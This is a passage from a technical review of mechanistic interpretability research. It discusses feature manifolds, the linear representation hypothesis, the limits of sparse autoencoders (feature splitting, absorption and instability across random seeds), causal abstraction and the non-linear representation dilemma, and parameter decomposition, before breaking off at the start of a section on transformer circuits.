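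The curve affects the model's behaviour. Replacing only the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for another count changed where Claude broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the curve is a compromise, because 150 perpendicular directions would use too many dimensions and a single line would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart.

The count can also be described by discrete features. Gurnee and colleagues used a relative of the sparse autoencoder and found ten units that each responded to a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65. Combining the two or three active units reproduced the curve closely. They regard both descriptions as valid, but found the curve more helpful for explaining how the model detects that a line is nearly full. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up, at some offset, with the curve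 for the line's width. This rotation acts on the whole curve, so it is the kind of evidence that was missing for the days.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. The colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. Moving activations gradually between values, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly. Bhalla and colleagues propose a more general formula, in which each term is a point on a manifold (roughly, a smooth curve or surface) instead of a multiple of a fixed direction:

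activation vector = point on manifold 1 + point on manifold 2 + …

If every manifold is a ray, this becomes the original formula. The paper analyses this model without claiming that real networks satisfy it, and says that calling the shapes manifolds is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

The meaning of "feature" also changes if models can represent features as manifolds. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between each pair. Under this definition, the days of the week are one feature with seven values. A feature such as "mentions the Golden Gate Bridge" has only one value and is either present or absent.

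Researchers disagree on whether manifolds count against the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues place them outside its scope. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, include them in the hypothesis as something that the directions form. The disagreement is largely about words, since both groups report similar structure. A curve also doesn't rule out one-dimensional features. *How to track your tangent space* points out that features with strongly correlated values can produce curved shapes even when each has its own direction.

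### Weak and strong forms

Lee and colleagues credit Lewis Smith with splitting the hypothesis in 2024 into a weak form, that networks represent some features as directions, and a strong form, that they represent all features this way. Researchers have found plenty of evidence for the weak form, including directions for the sentiment of film reviews and the latitude of places.

Smith argued that no number of such examples can establish the strong form. Researchers mostly look for features with linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders, which are designed to find directions, so their successes provide little evidence about what they miss. A system can also act on information without representing it explicitly. For example, a chess program may prefer a move because a long search favoured it, without any internal state that represents the reason.

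A single counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, but the weak form rules out so little that it is very hard to refute. Lee and colleagues question whether the weak form deserves to be called a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues call the linear representation hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) give a counterexample to the strong form in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and store it in a single vector, to memorise and repeat up to nine random tokens. They then tried three methods of changing one stored token without changing the others. For two of the methods, they assumed that the network keeps each token, or each pair of adjacent tokens, in its own linear subspace. For the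 third, they assumed that a token has the same direction at every position, and that the length of its vector indicates its position. The table gives the share of changes that succeeded.

| Dimensions in the network's vector | One subspace per token | One subspace per pair | Position as length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

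The smallest networks seem to have used only the length. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation. In a simplified version, tokens in the first, second and third positions have lengths 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The network stores the sequence b, d, b as

1b + 0.1d + 0.01b = 1.01b + 0.1d

To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest contribution, b, and subtracts that contribution. The largest one left is d's, so the network outputs d next. This representation is decomposable, since the researchers could usually change one token without changing the rest. But it violates Olah's scaling requirement, because shortening a token's vector changes the token's position in the sequence instead of its intensity.

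The length-based method also worked on large networks that do have separate subspaces, so its success alone is weak evidence of an onion representation. The failure of the other two methods on small networks is stronger evidence, especially because the subspace method succeeded on small networks trained without feeding each output back in as the next input. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn onion representations too, but did not test this. Onion representations are suited only to recalling a sequence in order or in reverse.

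The onion can look linear if one chooses different features. In the simplified version, b has the value 1.01, with a 1 as its first and third digits because b occurs first and third, and d has the value 0.1. Each value multiplies a fixed direction, as in the original formula. The onion is a counterexample only if the features are "the token in first position", "the token in second position" and so on. It makes sense to choose these features because the network has to output them and the researchers managed to change them one at a time.

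## Features as the units of a sparse autoencoder

Researchers who accept the linear representation hypothesis usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find the directions. An SAE learns to approximate activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many papers call every unit of that dictionary a "feature", whether or not anyone has checked what it does.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

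An SAE takes an activation vector x from one place in a model and passes it through two layers. The encoder has one unit for each entry in the dictionary. Unit i multiplies x by its own weights eᵢ, adds a constant and applies a ReLU, so its activation is zero or positive:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder has a direction dᵢ of length one for each unit. It multiplies each direction by the unit's activation and adds the results to a constant vector c:

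x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two terms, averaged over many activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity with strength λ. When the dictionary has more directions than x has dimensions, many sums can reproduce x, and the penalty favours those with few active units. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each input.

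Neither term in the autoencoder's training loss includes the model's output. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) saw this as an advantage in *Towards Monosemanticity*, because they could use a unit's effect on the output as an independent check. But it also means that training doesn't distinguish information the model uses from information that is merely present.

### "Feature" and "latent"

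Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They reasoned that if some directions are interpretable, there may be a basic set of meaningful directions that combine to make the others. "We call these directions features", they wrote. On this definition, a feature belongs to the model, and an SAE may or may not find it. They left open whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact. But they also called the SAE's own units features, including all 4,096 in the run they studied most closely. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), published the month before, similarly calls an SAE's weights a "feature dictionary".

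In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet. They first used "feature" for a meaningful concept that a network represents, and then for a unit of the SAE's encoder. Their largest SAE had about 34 million units, of which roughly 65 per cent never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens. All of these units are features in the second sense, but the roughly 22 million inactive ones showed no sign of corresponding to a concept that the network represents.

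Other researchers call the units "latents", which leaves open whether they are features of the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a latent as "a learned feature of the SAE rather than a feature of the data". It is hard to use the term consistently, and the paper's own glossary describes some latents as "features in a larger SAE".

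Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). If latents are the model's features, they should meet all three conditions. They should also reflect something the model learned, not just the text it was processing.

### Larger and smaller dictionaries

Whoever trains an SAE chooses the number of latents, and that choice affects what the latents respond to. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE, three latents took its place, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Researchers call this feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a similar split in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for lower-case l. They don't consider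 this a problem in itself, since both latents are easy to identify and either grouping may be useful. But splitting counts against uniqueness. The model is the same whichever SAE one trains on it, so the number of latents can't be the number of features in the model.

Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only split what smaller ones already contain. They trained SAEs of different sizes on one layer of GPT-2 and moved latents between them. For example, they added latents from an SAE with 1,536 latents, one at a time, to an SAE with 768. If a latent carries information that the small SAE lacks, the reconstruction should improve. If the small SAE already has the information, the reconstruction now includes it twice and should get worse.

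Both happened, depending largely on the latent's cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) to its nearest neighbour in the small SAE. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to help, and 657 of the 1,536 were in this group. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest directions in the small SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. New latents of this kind appeared each of the four times the dictionary size was doubled, up to 12,288 latents, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

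Training ever larger dictionaries may not help, because their latents can be combinations of simpler ones. Using one latent for a combination is sparser than using two for its parts. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, or meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

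This is evidence, though not conclusive, that many latents aren't atomic. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent could also have a component specific to Einstein. The larger dictionary would then have found something missing from the parts.

### Absorption

The sparsity penalty can also create exceptions that a latent's description doesn't suggest. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along a direction s and the word "short" along a perpendicular direction t, both of length one. Its activation vector for "short" is then s + t. Two dictionaries can reproduce this vector perfectly:

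| Latents in the dictionary | Active on "short" | Penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|
| one along s, one along t | both, at 1 each | 2λ |
| one along s, one along s + t | only the latent along s + t, at √2 | 1.41λ |

Training favours the dictionary with the lower loss, in which the "starts with S" latent stays off for "short". The encoder can keep it off by subtracting any evidence of "short" from that latent's activation. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

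They reproduced it with four artificial features and an SAE with exactly four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature turned off whenever the specific feature was present. The latent for the specific feature pointed along the sum of the two feature directions. Peng and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it requires inputs with every combination of features, and "short" never occurs without its initial S.

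In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that identified tokens starting with S (F1 score of 0.81) but didn't activate on "short". A different latent activated on forms of the word "short". Its direction had a small component along a linear probe's direction for "starts with S", and it activated strongly enough to supply about as much of the probe's direction as the main latent normally would. When the researchers prompted the model to name the word's first letter, ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the answer of any latent they ablated. The effect disappeared when they first removed the probe's direction from that latent, so the model was relying on the "starts with S" information it carried.

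Chanin and colleagues detected absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. Absorption counts against atomicity, since the "short" latent combines two features. It also makes it unclear whether the other latent represents "starts with S" or that property minus a list of exceptions. In practice, a latent that seems to track deception might miss some cases for no apparent reason.

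### Different random seeds

The features an SAE learns may not be unique even when the dictionary size is fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that determines the starting weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

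Only 42 per cent of latents passed this test in SAEs for Pythia 160M, a small open language model, with about 33,000 latents per SAE. In SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, 30 per cent passed. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE had no partner in any of the other eight.

Latents without partners were harder to describe on average, but some were clearly interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its best match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would find. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty matched each other more closely than TopK SAEs did.

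A larger experiment makes the disagreement look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted how often each latent in one run had a match in the other 95. About 52 per cent of latents were stable (recurring in at least 95 per cent of runs) and about 10 per cent were unstable (recurring in at most 5 per cent). With longer training, the unstable share fell but levelled off near 8 per cent.

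The unstable latents also mattered less to GPT-2's predictions. When Gerasimov and colleagues left some latents out of the reconstruction and put the result back into the model, leaving out stable latents harmed its predictions much more than leaving out four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents mostly responded to superficial patterns such as word fragments, punctuation and capital letters.

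Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents, whose directions differ between runs, still span similar subspaces. They reproduced this with artificial activations in 32 dimensions, in which 80 features had unrelated directions and another 20 shared a plane. The SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but latents in the plane recurred in only about a quarter of runs, because many sets of directions can span the same plane.

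If this explanation is right, the seed selects one of several descriptions of real structure in the model. But the evidence for it is weaker in GPT-2 than in the artificial data. The unstable latents in GPT-2 have an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the whole space, and two subspaces that large would overlap a good deal by chance.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

If latents show what a model has learned, SAEs shouldn't produce equally convincing latents from a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE, and the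 researchers scored how well the descriptions predicted where the latents were active.

In the largest model, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained original. Scores were close to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that much of the score comes from the text. A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, and most positions don't contain that token, so an SAE can easily learn a latent for it.

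In the random networks, though, latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they tracked something more abstract. Because of this difference, Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models, but their result still counts against treating an interpretable latent as evidence of something the model learned.

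Retraining the SAE with different seeds separates the two cases better. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly, but the share of latents that recurred across seeds fell sharply.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the model. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. For Gemma 2 2B, this lowered the share of variance explained from 0.85 to 0.58. But the best single latent for a concept such as sentiment still predicted it with 0.70 accuracy, the same as in an ordinary SAE. With over 70,000 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

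In another version, the directions could move as long as their cosine similarity to their starting values stayed at 0.8 or above. These SAEs came close to ordinary ones on every measure. They explained 0.79 of the variance, and their descriptions scored 0.88, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. This is less surprising given that the constraint lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to give it a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to its starting point.

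Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance. But three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. This task may be harder than finding features in real activations, since about 20 features were active at once in only 100 dimensions. Still, a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

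### Useful without being canonical

A dictionary can be useful without being canonical. Paulo and Belrose suggest viewing latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. For example, a small dictionary may be enough to detect mathematical text, while distinguishing algebra from geometry may require a larger one. On this view, feature splitting lets researchers choose the level of detail.

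*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) shows how to test usefulness without assuming that latents are the model's true features. The researchers used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". The relevant properties were the two names and their order, so the researchers could build a reference dictionary from labelled sentences. Its direction for a name was the average activation over sentences with that name in a given role, minus the average over all sentences. They then tried to change these properties inside the model by editing either latents or the reference directions. Some SAEs trained on sentences of this kind worked about as well as the reference. But the test requires someone to already know the relevant properties, which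 researchers had hoped SAEs would discover.

Usefulness on particular tasks also can't support claims about everything a model represents. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a full list of features would let researchers verify that a model will never lie. That would require a complete dictionary and a latent for lying with no hidden exceptions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test, whether the unit is a neuron, a latent or something larger. If individual latents change with the seed but their subspace doesn't, the subspace may be the better candidate for a feature.

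## Features as variables in the network's computation

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a model, regardless of what later layers do with them. Some researchers therefore want "feature" to mean a variable in the program the network runs. By this definition, a direction is a feature only if the network uses it in its computation.

### Decompiling a network

The idea comes from reverse engineering software. Programmers write source code with named variables, and a compiler turns it into binary instructions without the names. Someone who has only the binary must work out which parts of memory hold which variables, and what each variable stands for. In Olah's comparison, a network's parameters are the binary, its architecture is the processor, its activations are the memory, and a neuron or direction is a variable.

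Olah points out that a line such as y = x + 5 means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y are, and that x and y get their meaning from how the rest of the program uses them. Similarly, one can understand a weight only by understanding the activations it connects. Nobody can check what a network does with every possible image, but a program describes the network's behaviour on all of them in a manageable number of steps.

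Lewis Smith notes in *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024) that a variable in this sense doesn't have to match a human concept. A chemical structure that only AlphaFold recognised would therefore count as a feature.

The analogy with a compiled program is imperfect because a compiled program usually has source code that shows what the variables were. Nobody wrote source code for a network, so there may be no single clean program to recover. Researchers who define features as the basic variables of a network's algorithm often use "feature" more loosely in practice, for any property that a model represents and that they can manipulate to change its behaviour in a sensible way. The best candidates for true variables come from small networks trained on tasks with a known mathematical structure.

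### Three accounts of one multiplication

One such task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) examined a small transformer that had learned to add numbers modulo 113. The network converts each number into angles and represents their sines and cosines. It can then add two angles, a and b, using the identity

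cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

This requires multiplying, but the network's MLP has only weighted sums and ReLUs. Researchers have given three accounts of how it manages:

1. The original paper treated the MLP as a multiplier and confirmed this by checking every possible input. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. The check showed what the MLP computed but not how.
2. A later hypothesis used the fact that xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. ReLU neurons can approximate each square with a series of straight lines, and the next layer can subtract one from the other.
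3. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024) found that the MLP actually approximates an integral of trigonometric functions that equals the right answer. Each neuron contributes something like one thin rectangle of the area under a curve.

The three accounts describe the same inputs and outputs for the MLP but different variables in between. For example, the second account includes the square of x + y as a variable, and the third does not. Researchers had verified the network's behaviour on every input before they knew which account was right, and even that check is impossible for larger models.

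### Properties or objects?

Suppose an image model has to name four kinds of object: red cubes, red eggs, blue cubes and blue eggs. One layer represents them at the points (±1, ±1), where the first coordinate is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. Later layers use colour and shape separately. If a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder with four latents on this layer, two dictionaries can reconstruct every activation perfectly:

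| Latents | Directions | Active on a red cube | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, blue, cube, egg | along the axes | red and cube, at 1 each | 2λ |
| red cube, red egg, blue cube, blue egg | along the diagonals | red cube only, at √2 | 1.41λ |

The sparsity penalty favours latents for objects, even though the network computes with their properties. With twenty training images and a larger dictionary, an autoencoder might learn one latent per image. These dictionaries range from memorised cases, through classes of input that the network treats alike, to the variables it uses.

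The middle of this spectrum is still useful, just as it is useful for software testers to divide inputs into classes and check a few cases from each. But object latents can mislead when the inputs change. They give no basis for predicting how the model will respond to a red ball, whereas a colour variable suggests that the model will treat it as red.

*Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses a similar example to distinguish features of the activations from features of the model. In another example, ten ReLU neurons together approximate x². Later layers use only the direction that gives x², and the nine directions perpendicular to it are by-products. The activations alone don't show which direction matters. Activations can also contain patterns that the network ignores, and GPT-2's circles for days and months may be an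 example.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Composed Features in Small Toy Models* (2024), Anders, Neo and colleagues tested the preference for objects. They trained a small network on inputs that combined one of two features with one of another two, and the network arranged the four features along two perpendicular axes, much like colour and shape above. Sparse autoencoders trained on its activations mostly learned the combinations. They recovered the individual features better when three-quarters of the inputs contained a single feature, but still not reliably. With that mix of inputs, the average penalty in the version with coordinates of ±1 would be 1.25λ for properties and 1.41λ for objects, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the remaining failures.

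A reader of the post objected in the comments that the diagonals were the natural directions for this data. This was accepted in a reply for the dataset in which the two features always had equal strength. The same applies to the cubes and eggs, whose four points are the corners of a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees puts the objects, rather than the properties, along the axes.

We can choose between the descriptions only by looking at how later layers use the coordinates, and sometimes even that doesn't give us a reason to prefer one. If the model scores "red cube" by adding the colour and shape coordinates, we can describe the same calculation as combining evidence about colour and shape or as reading the direction for red cubes. The descriptions differ only if some part of the network uses colour alone, such as a neuron that responds to red things of any shape.

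### Causal abstraction

One can test whether a network uses a proposed variable by changing it. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the algorithm's variables correctly predicts the effects of matching interventions on the network. The usual test has four steps:

1. Write down an algorithm, such as "find the colour, find the shape, and combine them into a name".
2. Choose the part of the activations that is supposed to hold each variable.
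3. Run the network on two inputs, and copy one variable's part of the activations from the second run into the first.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm, and check whether the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

The third step is a kind of activation patching called an interchange intervention. For example, copying the first coordinate from a blue egg, (−1, −1), into a red cube, (1, 1), gives (−1, 1). If this coordinate is the colour variable, the network should output "blue cube". The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

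Object latents do worse on this test. Copying the component along the red-cube diagonal from a red egg into a red cube gives (0, 0), which represents none of the four objects, so the latents don't behave like four variables that can be set separately. But an algorithm with a single variable for which object it is also passes, because copying both coordinates swaps the whole object. The test can therefore rule out some algorithms and still leave more than one.

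A variable in a real network may not have its own neurons, so Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation of the activation space to give each variable its own coordinates. A rotation can isolate only linear subspaces, so the method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which the definition of causal abstraction does not require.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

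Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map from activations to variables can be any invertible function. They proved that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. Their result concerns interventions that use values from real inputs, as most experiments do. It makes five assumptions:

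- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations, so no information is lost.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

A version of the cubes and eggs example shows why this can happen. Suppose the layer gives each object an arbitrary serial number instead of representing its colour and shape, and the rest of the network looks that number up in a table. A researcher can still define a map that converts 1 to (red, cube), 2 to (red, egg), 3 to (blue, cube) and 4 to (blue, egg). To change a red cube's colour, the researcher converts 1 to (red, cube), replaces red with blue, and converts (blue, cube) back to 3. The network then answers "blue cube", as the algorithm predicts, even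 though only the researcher's map separates colour from shape.

Sutter and colleagues found that they could learn such maps in practice. One network received four vectors and had to answer whether the first two matched if and only if the last two did. The proposed algorithm checked whether each pair matched, then compared the two results. When the map was a rotation, accuracy fell substantially in the network's third layer, which would suggest that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. When the map was nonlinear, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80 per cent even in networks with random weights.

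Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. They could align the algorithm even with the models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task, and could align it perfectly with untrained models of every size. With a linear map, however, alignment accuracy in the model with 410 million parameters rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and approached 100 per cent only after full training.

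Not every algorithm was easy to fit in the experiments. One proposed algorithm for the equality task copied the first vector into a variable, and its accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear map was too small. The map for the language task also failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data. Requiring a map to work on new kinds of input would therefore exclude at least some spurious matches, although the theorem doesn't cover how well a learned map generalises.

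A linear map makes the test informative but could miss variables that a network stores in other ways, such as the onion representations of Csordás and colleagues. An unrestricted map can find those variables, but it can also find ones that aren't there. Researchers had the same argument about how complex a probe should be and never resolved it. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to believe the relevant features are linear, and otherwise some compromise between accuracy and complexity.

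### Looking for parts in the weights

Activations are the results of a computation, while the weights determine how the network carries it out. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore proposed splitting the weights into "parameter components". The components should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. For example, a network might store a single fact, such as that the sky is blue, across many neurons and layers. If one component holds this fact, removing that component should change the output when the network needs the fact, but not otherwise.

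Storing a full set of weights for every component takes too much memory. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, instead split each weight matrix W into simple pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads the incoming activations along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows superposition. A second network learns to predict which subcomponents matter for each input. Training reduces the others by random amounts and penalises any change in the output. This method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks.

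Removing any combination of the unimportant subcomponents, not just all of them at once, must leave the output unchanged. Suppose two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as important. The same rule discourages feature splitting. A decomposition might otherwise contain a separate narrow subcomponent for each input. Under random removal, many of the supposedly unused subcomponents stay partly active and distort the output.

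In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Besides removing subcomponents at random, they searched for the combinations whose removal did the most damage. Their decomposition had 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use overall and 205 on average at each token position. Many were easy to interpret, such as one in an attention layer that responded to the word "it" and another that responded to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Most query and key subcomponents in the layer they studied closely were spread over several attention heads, which suggests that a head is not always the right unit either.

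As the number of available subcomponents varied from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, counting only those active at least once per million tokens. In transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. This is good evidence that the method avoids one problem with sparse autoencoders, at least in small models.

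The decomposition is far from exact. With only the important subcomponents active, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training. A 20-step search for harmful removals found ones that changed the output moderately (a KL divergence of 0.83, where 0 means no change). After 320 steps the divergence was 40, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to withstand every such search, but they can't yet say how much it should withstand. They also saw signs that some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations.

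*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) used a related method to split all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. Removing one pair of components from the weights substantially suppressed an attention pattern that GPT-2 uses to choose between names. Some components combined mechanisms that a finer decomposition might separate.

The weights also don't always favour the properties over the objects. If a matrix passes the points for cubes and eggs to the next layer unchanged, we can split it into a part that copies colour and a part that copies shape, and every object needs both. We can also split it along the diagonals, and then every object needs only one part, because the other outputs zero. The diagonals are therefore the better split if we want to use as few parts as possible for each object. Colour and shape would be better if most inputs had only one of the two properties,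 so the choice depends on the data as well as the weights.

### One true decomposition?

Most of these methods assume there is something definite to find. Braun and colleagues accept that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is accurate, but object that it "fails to carve the network at its joints". The phrase comes from Plato, who compared good classification to cutting up an animal at its joints. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same image to describe the aim of decomposition.

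Williams and colleagues think the image rests on the unexamined assumption that a network has one natural decomposition, whatever one wants to explain. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one. A neuron's firing may be a simple step in one explanation, while another explains the firing itself in terms of ion channels. They recommend explanatory pluralism, which accepts several models for different purposes, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The best decomposition for controlling the network's outputs might then differ from the best one for detecting deception, and feature splitting wouldn't necessarily be a fault.

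Pluralism works well for the cubes and eggs, because "which object is it" and "which colour and which shape" are compatible descriptions, one coarser than the other, and both can pass the causal test. It helps less with modular addition. The second and third accounts of the multiplication disagree about what individual neurons contribute, so they can't both be correct, whatever the researcher's purposes.

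Even if a network's computation has natural divisions, there may be no single list of features for each layer that suits every part of the network using it. Suppose a model represents a thousand animals using fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. A later part of the network that uses size is simple to describe in terms of attributes, but needs a thousand small connections if the units are animals. A part that stores a fact about cats needs one connection from a cat unit, or fifty from the attributes, so neither list suits both parts. Parameter decomposition may work better here because it describes each part by what it reads and writes, and doesn't require all the parts to share a list.

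Bushnaq and colleagues call components that meet all their criteria strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms. In a footnote, they add that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

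## What researchers have called a circuit

Researchers look for circuits to explain how the parts of a network work together, not just what each part represents. A circuit is always some kind of graph, with nodes connected by edges. Researchers differ on what the nodes and edges are, what range of inputs a circuit covers, and whether people have to understand the graph for it to count as a circuit.

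### Vision circuits

In the 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues, the nodes of a circuit are neurons or directions, and the edges are the weights between adjacent layers. In one of their examples, from InceptionV1, a simple early curve detector connects to a more sophisticated later one for the same angle. A 5×5 grid of weights connects them, with one weight for each position of the early detector relative to the later one. When the early detector fires at a given position, it raises the later one's activation if the weight for that position is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

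The positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later detector therefore responds when short pieces of curve line up to form a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights at the same points, and the whole pattern rotates with the angle of the later detector. The grid slightly simplifies the picture by combining two sets of weights and ignoring a ReLU between them. Olah and colleagues also didn't understand the role of many smaller weights.

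The weights are the same for every image, so the circuit applies to all inputs. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) checked this account of the weights in *Curve Circuits* by comparing the hand-built curve neurons with the originals across many curve sizes and angles, and found a close match.

The purpose of the work was to find an algorithm, although the essay's definition of a circuit doesn't mention one. Olah and colleagues argued that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

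### Attention-only transformers and induction heads

In a transformer, the connections between positions depend on the text, because attention does. To deal with this, Elhage and colleagues studied very small transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, with one or two attention layers and no MLPs. They multiplied out the weight matrices so that the output became a sum of separate paths from the input tokens to the logits. With one layer, this gives

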